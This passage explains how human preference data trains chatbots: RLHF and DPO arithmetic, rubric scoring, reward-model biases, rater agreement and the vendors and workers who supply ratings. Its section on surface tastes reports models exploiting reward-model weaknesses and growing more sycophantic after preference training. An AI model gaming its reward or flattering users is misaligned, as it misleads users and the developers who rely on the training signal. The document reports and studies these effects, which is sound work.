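Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of the tenant's answers. With β = 1, a gap of 0.99 makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, which reproduces the raters' split of 73 to 27. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 21,000 to 1. If a fifth of the raters had clicked at random, the odds would still be about 2,300 to 1. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so these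 figures show the direction of the effect rather than its size.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made its models worse at some standard language tests. It countered this by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the models for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text.

Meta had to keep collecting comparisons as its chat model changed, because a reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. New batches arrived every week, and the researchers trained five successive versions of the chat model. For the early versions they used the simpler method of rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest.

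### Skipping the reward model

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, does without the reward model by rearranging the ideal solution above. If the scores determine how far the model's probabilities should move, then the movement of the probabilities also reveals the scores. Solving for a single score leaves a term that would be expensive to calculate, but this term depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both answers and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

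> L = −ln σ( β ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − β ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) )

where p(chosen) and p(rejected) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two complete answers, and p₀ again marks the starting model.

In the tenant example, the worker chose B. At the start, p and p₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if B becomes twice as likely and A half as likely. Each adjustment makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In the original experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

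The worker's task is the same whether the model is trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler to run, but it normally learns from a fixed set of answers, while in reinforcement learning the reward model also scores the new answers that the language model produces as it changes. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose reinforcement learning for this reason when they post-trained an open model at Amazon, as they describe in *Rufus-Air*. In the original DPO experiments, on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, DPO did as well as conventional RLHF or better. Wang and colleagues preferred a different reinforcement learning algorithm because earlier work with similar preference data had found it substantially better than DPO.

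### Scoring with a rubric

For a rubric with three criteria, the score S is

> S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a new rubric for the tenant gives 5 points for explaining that the rules depend on location, 3 for advising a written request and 2 for a courteous tone. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but omits the written request scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

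Whether 0.7 is a good score depends on how the other answers scored. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the software compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. Training then makes the 0.7 answer slightly more likely, the 1.0 answer much more likely, and the other two less likely.

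Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores in the group. A lone answer that beats 15 equal ones by 0.1 is then reinforced as strongly as one that beats them by a full point, so small grading errors can have large effects. Chang and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread when they trained their model to search the web, and the version without this step did better at every matched test.

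The weights also determine which faults an answer can make up for elsewhere. An answer that never mentions location can still score 0.5 by being courteous and recommending a letter, the same score as an answer that only explains the location problem. A worker who thinks this is wrong has to change the weights or add a penalty, because the formula has no other way to mark a criterion as essential.

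Rubrics and reward models can also work together. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its newest open models, describes a reward model that scores each answer on several rubrics. The average of those scores replaces a single overall mark.

### How much human data projects use

The best-documented human datasets differ in what they count:

| Project | Demonstrations | Human preference data |
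|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues | about 13,000 | rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| *Llama 2* (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| HelpSteer3 (2025), Wang and colleagues | none | 40,476 comparisons, each by three to five raters |

InstructGPT's rankings contain 6 to 36 pairs each, which amounts to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, so the gap between it and Llama 2 is smaller than it looks. HelpSteer3 involved at least 121,000 separate judgements from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

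For Llama 2, Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from other sources because a smaller number of carefully written ones gave better results. When the researchers examined 180 examples by hand, they found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the workers'. They moved their effort to comparisons, which helps explain why Llama 2 has about 50 times as many comparisons as demonstrations.

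Recent open projects often commission little or no new human work. Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million fine-tuning examples from public datasets, many with answers written by other models. For the final RLHF stage, they took 75,815 prompts from a public set of human comparisons but did not train on the human choices. A ready-made reward model supplied all the scores, so human preferences could influence the new model only through that reward model's own training. The stage still raised the model's result on a test of difficult open-ended prompts, judged by another language model, from 83.1% to 89.1%.

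*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes making preference pairs by pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and treating the stronger model's as the chosen one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the number of these pairs as 125,000. Olmo 3 also used another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations.

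Other projects reuse human data. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, some of Arena's public votes and artificial safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture, so the preferences of one group of raters can shape several models. NVIDIA still collects new preference data, some of which is in the training data for Nemotron 3.5.

These reports say little about the companies with the most advanced models, which publish much less about their data. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models to use as raters.

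### Learning raters' surface tastes

The worker chose B for the tenant because A contained a made-up deadline. But B is also shorter and cooler in tone than A, and the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. A reward model learns whatever features tend to accompany winning answers, which can include ones that have nothing to do with quality.

Length is the best-studied example. In the public votes from Arena, Chang and colleagues found that chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. The difference was much smaller in HelpSteer3 (439 against 373) and in Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset (79 against 73). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no difference in the data it examines, with averages of 956 and 940 characters. These averages cannot show that people like length for its own sake, since a longer answer may also be more complete.

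Tests that keep the content fixed are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on HelpSteer3's English comparisons and another on its multilingual ones. When a correct answer and an incorrect one were both concise, each model favoured the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was wordy, the rate fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual one. The two sets came from different vendors and used different kinds of prompts, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but the choice of comparisons clearly mattered.

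In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on a "style-conflict" test set that they built from Arena votes. The models agreed with the voters between 20% and 51% of the time. The cases were deliberately awkward, but four of the five models did worse than random guessing would have. Editing the models' last layer raised average agreement by 18 percentage points, to only about 51%.

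Reward models can also score an answer too highly because it sounds confident. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. This made five reward models 22.6% less accurate on average at picking the correct answer over a wrong one. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when hedged. For a question like the tenant's, such a reward model could score the answer that gives a deadline above the one that says the deadline varies.

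Reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias. If a reward model adds 0.1 to the scores of longer answers and β is also 0.1, the ideal solution makes the longer of two otherwise equal answers 2.7 times as likely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Better language models may make this worse. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so NVIDIA built a larger reward model.

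Developers try to correct for length, as Chang and colleagues did by taking points off long answers. But Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, penalised wordy correct answers so heavily that concise wrong ones could score higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can also push the language model towards exploiting another.

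Human preference data tend to reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user, but raters aren't its only source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, although models had produced or judged most of the preference pairs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured shifts towards sycophancy during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In SmolLM3, one of the model families it studied, the two shifts were about equal.

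## Instructions, disagreement and whose preferences count

A reward model learns its raters' tastes, but raters must also follow the developer's guidelines, which are written instructions on what makes an answer good. Strict guidelines leave raters little to decide, while under loose ones two careful raters can make opposite choices between the same two answers without either breaking a rule.

### How far guidelines bind a rater

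Wang and colleagues wrote long, detailed guidelines for HelpSteer3. Raters had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They could use length or simplicity of language only to break a tie on everything else. To call one answer "much better", a rater had to have scored it at least two points higher for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Raters also explained each choice in a sentence or two, without using phrases like "I think that". They had to skip any request for legal advice, which would have included the tenant's question.

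Even these rules leave room for judgement. In one of the guidelines' examples, one answer names the right winner of the Euro 2024 football final but gets the date and city wrong. Another gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner. Raters should prefer the first answer, despite its two mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know who won. When it is less obvious what the user mainly wants to know, the rater has to work out which mistake matters most.

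Ouyang and colleagues asked the InstructGPT contractors for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. The contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A much more helpful answer could still win an evaluation if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as therapy or legal advice. If a user wanted a letter threatening to spread rumours about a landlord's family, the training rules favoured writing it, while the evaluation rules would probably have favoured a refusal.

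The researchers also rewrote confusing instructions during the project and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Such changes can improve the guidelines, but unless the developer redoes the earlier work, the dataset will mix judgements made under different rules. The Project Lily reviewer who complained of changing and contradictory rules was describing the same problem from a worker's perspective.

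An instruction can have effects that its writers didn't want. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

When guidelines are vague, raters have to interpret them themselves. Coyne points out that a contractor told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the community. Different raters will apply different standards, and the reward model learns from a mix of all three. Coyne calls this *fragmentation* and suggests it may partly explain why raters often disagree.

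Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much freedom raters have. They used two public datasets of human safety comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 21 principles from another project. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured. When principles favour different answers, the rater has to decide which principle should win, and when no principle favours either answer, the rater has no guidance from them. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs.

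In other pairs, every principle that favoured either answer favoured the same one. Raters on HH-RLHF still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time, and raters on PKU-SafeRLHF did so 14.4% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because the 21 principles were not the raters' instructions, and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o's judgements of which answer each principle favoured are also debatable. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but they were comparing its choices with its own readings of those principles.

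### Who labelled InstructGPT

OpenAI used four criteria to choose the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data:

- **Flagging.** Candidates marked toxic, sexual, political or otherwise sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.
- **Ranking.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with themselves.
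- **Writing.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

Ouyang and colleagues aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing, but treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively. They included the self-assessment because they wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about many groups, and they could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

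Information about the team comes from a voluntary survey, which 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered. About 53% identified as Southeast Asian and 32% as White, and respondents could give more than one ethnicity. By nationality, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, about four people each, and 17% were American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a degree. *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of the literature, gives 53% as the share of labellers based in Southeast Asia, but the question was about ethnicity, not location. It found no comparable information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models.

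Two years earlier, the 21 labellers who answered a similar survey for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American. The researchers argued that labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect, especially on tasks where people might disagree.

All 19 contractors who answered a survey about their work on InstructGPT agreed that the instructions were clear, but the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A comparison group that OpenAI had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time, so choosing people who agreed with the researchers didn't produce a team that agreed more among themselves, though the two groups may not have judged the same material. On the earlier summarization project, the researchers had agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the InstructGPT contractors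 agreed about as often on a much broader task. For most of InstructGPT's comparisons, OpenAI collected only one opinion, so it couldn't see where a second contractor would have disagreed.

### How often raters agree

A percentage can flatter raters, because two people choosing at random between two answers will agree half the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ) instead, which takes chance into account:

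> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.5. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. A weighted version, common for preference data, penalises a strong disagreement more than a slight one.

Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted κ of 0.890 for HelpSteer3. They attribute it to strict recruitment and quality control, and to removing outlying judgements and pairs on which raters differed widely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes the previous dataset in the series, shows how much difference such removal can make.

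Three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to call a tie. The researchers kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pair if those scores spanned more than two points. For example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The researchers then left out of training any pair whose average score rounded to zero, such as one scored −1, −1 and 1. Agreement rose from 0.489 on the raw scores to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second, and the two steps removed about 30% of the pairs. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations, while acknowledging that some differences between raters were matters of preference rather than misunderstanding.

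A κ of 0.890 therefore describes only the judgements that were kept, and other recent figures are much lower. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts agreement among Anthropic's early raters at 63%. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed in about a quarter of cases, though this is a stricter test than agreement between two people.

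The lowest figure comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which people compared the quality of writing by different models. Pairs of raters agreed barely more than half the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ, was 0.070. When the researchers modelled each person's choices separately, they found that individuals tended to follow their own priorities consistently and differed mostly in how much weight they gave to each quality of the writing.

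### Mistakes, unclear tasks and real differences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including judgements left out of the original HelpSteer2 release. Raters had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, and could assign more than one cause to a pair. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, unclear prompts in about a fifth of each, and length in 38% and 44%. The percentages for causes are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately about them (κ just under 0.6).

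Voting works well on simple mistakes. If three raters each have an 80% chance of noticing the made-up deadline in the tenant's Answer A, and they work independently, a majority will notice it 90% of the time. With five raters, it's 94%. Voting doesn't help when most raters miss the same mistake. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake but doesn't remove it. If four raters score B at 2 and a fifth accidentally enters −2, the average is 1.2 instead of 2.

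When a task is unclear, annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. One HelpSteer2 user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer introduced itself as a server, and the other produced a command prompt and waited for input. A majority vote teaches the model to guess the more popular reading. An average score near zero treats the answers as equally good, which may be fair, but neither method teaches the model to ask what the user meant. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example from an older kind of labelling task. Asked whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances in general, 82 people said yes, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. Clearer instructions might settle the question, but more votes wouldn't, because the answer depends on how one relates electronics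 to technology.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone read carefully and understood the task. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer offered some, and the other objected that physical discipline isn't acceptable. A majority vote ignores the smaller side. Averaging can hide the disagreement, because if half the raters give −3 and half give 3, the result is zero, the same as if no rater had a preference.

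A reward model trained on combined labels can't easily distinguish pairs that divide raters from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one this way to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores. It scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher when raters agreed, and 1.34 points higher when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. For pairs that most raters considered tied, the gap was 0.86. The model distinguished divisive pairs better when the researchers trained it on every rater's label and had it predict a range of scores instead of one. A developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do when people are divided.

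### Three roles for a rater

Coyne argues that the right way to handle disagreement depends on the raters' role, which developers seldom make clear. In the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, so the designers can overrule a rater who disagrees with them.

In the *evidence* model, raters know something the designers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. They may know a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or their views may be evidence of what a community believes. Coyne treats these cases separately because they require different raters. A pharmacist is a good source on doses but may have no special knowledge of what the public finds offensive.

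In the *authority* model, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not their answer is correct by any outside standard. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single contractor has no such right. A group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

| Role of raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to combine answers |
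|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share of votes on each side |
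| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

Which answer is preferred can depend on whose ratings count. In an invented example, a user asks for a line containing a racial slur from a well-known rap song. One answer quotes the line in full, and the other replaces the slur with a dash. Of 100 raters, 62 prefer the full quotation and 38 prefer the dash. Ten of the raters belong to the group the slur targets, and eight of those ten prefer the dash.

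Under the extension model, the correct rating is the one that follows company policy. If the developer doesn't want its chatbot to print slurs, the 62 raters have made a mistake, and the developer can retrain them or stop using them. A few raters who understood the policy would have been enough, instead of 100.

If the developer wants evidence of what the community finds offensive, the 62–38 split provides it, and reducing the split to a simple majority would discard much of that evidence. Coyne recommends this model for offensive words in popular music. If the developer instead wants to know whether the word hurts the people it targets, the ten raters from that group probably know more than the other 90, and it would be sensible to ask many more people like them. In both cases, the developer still has to decide what to do with the evidence.

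Under the authority model, the chatbot quotes the slur if the 100 raters fairly represent the population and the developer has agreed to accept the majority's vote, even if the company's staff dislike the result. One could object that a majority shouldn't decide how a chatbot uses a word aimed at a minority, and that the ten raters should get extra weight or a veto. Better rating data wouldn't resolve that objection, because it is about what makes a vote fair.

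Real projects mix these roles, sometimes in ways that conflict. InstructGPT mostly fits the extension model, since its researchers selected contractors who agreed with them. But they also asked contractors to assess their own knowledge of particular groups, which the researchers may have lacked, and this fits the evidence model. Authority and extension are incompatible, because a developer can't let raters decide on the public's behalf while removing those who disagree with the developer. Coyne warns that a developer that claims to have deferred to raters, but kept control over their judgements, could appear to have passed on responsibility for harm when it is still responsible.

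Coyne's remedy is to split a rating into separate questions and choose a model for each. A company could decide its chatbot's tone, experts could check doses, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. That seems more sensible than asking one contractor which answer is better overall, but it would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the parts when they conflict, a difficulty Coyne acknowledges. The authority model is also hard for developers to satisfy. InstructGPT's screened team would not qualify, and neither would HelpSteer3's specialists, whom the vendors recruited for their degrees, work experience or languages.

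### Does the rater's background matter?

If raters' backgrounds affect their labels, a developer can change a model's behaviour by hiring different raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) tests this with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. The researchers varied whose ratings they trained on and how they used them. Both affected the resulting models, but how they used the ratings had the larger effect. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxic output 53% more than majority voting did, and using a five-point scale reduced it 22% more than a two-way choice did.

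For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators did much to shape the work. Those people imposed categories that could be quite arbitrary, and most of those involved took them for granted. The paper questions the focus of earlier research, which had largely treated annotators' own subjectivity as a major source of biased labels. On their account, replacing the annotators would change little if the new ones had to use the same categories.

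Their fieldwork predates chatbots, and a worker who sorts pictures into fixed categories has less freedom than one who chooses between two letters. Still, preference data shows signs of the same thing. In HelpSteer3, raters managed by Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those managed by the translation company Translated more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, though the two groups also judged different prompts.

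In the 2026 study of writing quality, by contrast, raters doing the same job differed widely. One preferred the models that reason before answering 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them overall in only 37% of cases. The individual rater probably matters more, and the instructions less, when the instructions ask for an opinion instead of giving a definite rule. A developer who recruits a more varied group of raters but gives them HelpSteer3's order of priorities may therefore get labels that are less varied than the raters.

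## Who does the work and through which companies

Most AI developers buy this work from a *vendor*, a company that recruits and manages data workers and sells their output. Some vendors also use staffing agencies, so a rater can be two or three companies away from the engineers who train models on the ratings.

### How an order reaches a worker

For a March 2026 investigation in The Verge, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers and spoke to people who had managed projects at vendors. People across the industry described much the same sequence to him. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists work until they have produced enough data for a batch. The vendor then pauses the project while the developer checks how the new data affects the model. The developer may then order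 more, ask for organic chemists only, move to another vendor, or decide that it has enough chemistry data.

The developer decides what to buy, how much, and when to stop. It often also sets the standard for a good answer. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's researchers wrote the guidelines, while Scale AI and Translated managed the raters.

The vendor controls most of what a worker notices from day to day. It recruits people, passes on the instructions, releases tasks, sets pay and time limits, and decides whom to drop. It has usually given the developer a cost estimate. If the developer then changes the instructions so that each task takes longer, the estimate is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or presses people to work faster. A staffing agency, if there is one, puts the worker on its payroll and keeps part of what the vendor pays. The worker can turn a task down, though someone who needs the money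 for rent may not feel free to.

Vendors often get little warning themselves. A senior employee at one of the larger vendors told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark", and that the vendor therefore keeps its workers in the dark too. Only about half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, so a vendor that insisted on more notice could easily lose the order to a rival.

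Four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | Example | Who recruits | Who sets the tasks | Who pays the worker | How the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Workers sign themselves up | The customer | The customer, through Amazon | The customer stops posting tasks |
| Managed outsourcing | GlobalLogic, for Google | GlobalLogic and staffing agencies | Google and GlobalLogic | GlobalLogic or an agency | A layoff, or the end of a contract |
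| Expert network | Mercor | Mercor, with an AI interviewer | The developer, through Mercor's managers | Mercor | Mercor pauses or cancels the project |
| Direct employment | xAI's tutors | The developer | The developer | The developer | A layoff |

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Customers posted small jobs, such as labelling a picture or transcribing a recording, usually for a few cents each. Workers chose from thousands of these jobs. Nobody managed the workers as a team, and customers paid only after accepting the results.

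This suits a job that a stranger can learn in a minute, but works less well for comparing two long answers about tenancy law, where a rater may need training, a chance to ask questions and some relevant knowledge.

Amazon stopped admitting new customers on July 30, 2026, and closed the marketplace permanently on September 30. According to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), customers had until October 30 to approve or reject finished work, and so decide whether to pay for it. Amazon would then automatically approve any work left undecided. Workers had until November 30 to check their payment settings, a month longer than Amazon first allowed.

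Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an "assessment" of its services. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that up to 46% of the site's workers were using AI models for their tasks. That would have made the data less valuable to anyone paying for human judgement. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said that Amazon had put fewer resources into the site for years while rivals arrived, and that many workers had moved to them. The two explanations could both be true, but demand for human work hadn't disappeared, since the rivals were recruiting people to train AI models.

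Pawloski began taking tasks in 2008, while on maternity leave. In 2012, after losing her job, she made it her full-time work because it let her care for a son with special needs. She said some people were still doing it more or less full time when Amazon announced the closure. They had 35 days to find other work.

### Several employers on one Google project

GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, supplies Google with people to rate and correct the output of its AI products, including the Gemini chatbot. One of them was Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost ten years. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) recounts how he answered a LinkedIn message from a recruiter looking for teachers. In May 2023 he became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", most of whom have a master's degree or a doctorate.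 He graded and rewrote the model's answers, and sometimes wrote detailed instructions for training Google's products.

By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week. When this wasn't enough, it brought in staffing agencies, and people on the same project then had different employers. The raters described the results in a letter to the heads of GlobalLogic and Google Cloud, the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*:

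- **Full-time GlobalLogic employees** had sick leave, paid time off and holiday pay.
- **Temporary staff hired directly by GlobalLogic** had sick leave only. Levario spent his first year as a temporary worker.
- **Staff from outside agencies** had none of these unless local law required it.

Fraizer reports that agency staff also earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did, because the agencies took a cut. In the raters' survey, 82.5% of respondents had no paid time off. The letter doesn't give the number of respondents, and people with complaints may have been more likely to take part, but the evidence for the three sets of terms doesn't depend on the survey.

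The raters wrote to both companies because each controlled part of what they wanted. GlobalLogic could give its temporary staff paid holidays. It could also hire the agency workers directly or move them to other agencies and renegotiate the rates, as the letter asked. But Google, which is owned by Alphabet, decided whether to keep buying the service. Google denied responsibility for the terms. "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," a spokesperson told Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*.

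GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and the number of raters fell from about 1,800 in January to about 1,400 in May. Rachael Sawyer, who worked there through an agency, told Fraizer that people found out on a Monday morning when their logins no longer worked.

### Katya's interview with Melvin

Expert networks recruit professionals for short projects in their own fields. Mercor is one of the largest. According to Contrary Research, its three founders began by matching software developers in India with American start-ups, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets from their dorm rooms. By mid-2023 they had too many candidates to handle this way, so they built an AI interviewer that assessed people by video in 20 minutes. When AI developers then started looking for experts to train their models, Mercor already had a way to find them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take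 Your Job* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Mercor was placing tens of thousands of professionals, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Katya, who later wrote rubrics for Mercor, told Dzieza that she had left freelance journalism for graduate school and then content marketing, but found that AI had automated much of the work. On LinkedIn, she saw a company called Crossing Hurdles advertising copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, which asked her to do an on-camera interview with an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab.

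A few weeks later Mercor invited her to apply. She was still unemployed and urgently needed a new place to live, so this time she switched on her webcam. Melvin was a male voice with no face, and its questions were specific to her résumé. She found the conversation strange but mostly pleasant. After another few weeks Mercor emailed her an offer. She signed the contract immediately, which meant accepting a background check and installing monitoring software on her computer.

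The project was already under way when Katya joined its Slack channel. She enjoyed the job and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, Mercor abruptly paused the project. A few days later, a supervisor told everyone in the channel that Mercor had cancelled it. Katya had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.

Several days later, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered Katya a job evaluating English learners' conversations with a chatbot. If she signed, the introductory call would start in 45 minutes. She had just seen how quickly a project could vanish, so she accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. She has since applied for dozens of projects and has gotten three in all, which Dzieza describes as a fairly normal rate.

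The AI interviewer helps explain that rate. Human recruiters have time for only so many candidates, so a company that relies on them has to choose whom to see. Vendors have no reason to limit automated interviews, which cost them very little, though each one takes the applicant 20 minutes whether or not it leads to a job. Taking on too many people is also cheap, because vendors treat them as independent contractors and owe them nothing while they wait for work. A surplus even helps the vendor, since people take new tasks quickly when they know that others are waiting. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and some people have promoted its jobs so aggressively that several Reddit forums have banned any mention of the company.

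### Why projects stop

Some cancellations affect thousands of people at once. Lindsay, the graphic designer who tagged Instagram videos for Meta, was on one of the cancelled projects. Mercor had told everyone on it to expect work until the end of 2025. In early November a company representative announced that the project was ending because of "scope changes", and Mercor removed them from its Slack. They soon received an email invitation to a new project called Nova, which was the same job for lower pay, with no team leaders to ask for help.

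Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this is contract work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. Her description of the contract is fair, but it doesn't answer Lindsay's complaint about a project that stopped early and came back almost immediately on worse terms.

Other projects end because the model has improved. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had a year of steady work writing rubrics for prompts that the model couldn't handle. Late in 2025 he noticed that the model found the right papers for any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most, and his colleagues' output fell too. After the project ended, he found only requests for other experts, such as doctors and teachers. He had been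 out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

People can also lose their place on a project that is still running. DataAnnotation, the platform through which the vendor Surge AI hires, often doesn't tell workers that it has dropped them. They log in to an empty dashboard, which they call "the dash of death". An empty dashboard can also mean that there is no work that day, so workers may take a while to realise they have been dropped.

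The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in an essay excerpted by Longreads that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Even so, workers may get very little notice, because developers give the vendors so little.

### Raters on the developer's own payroll

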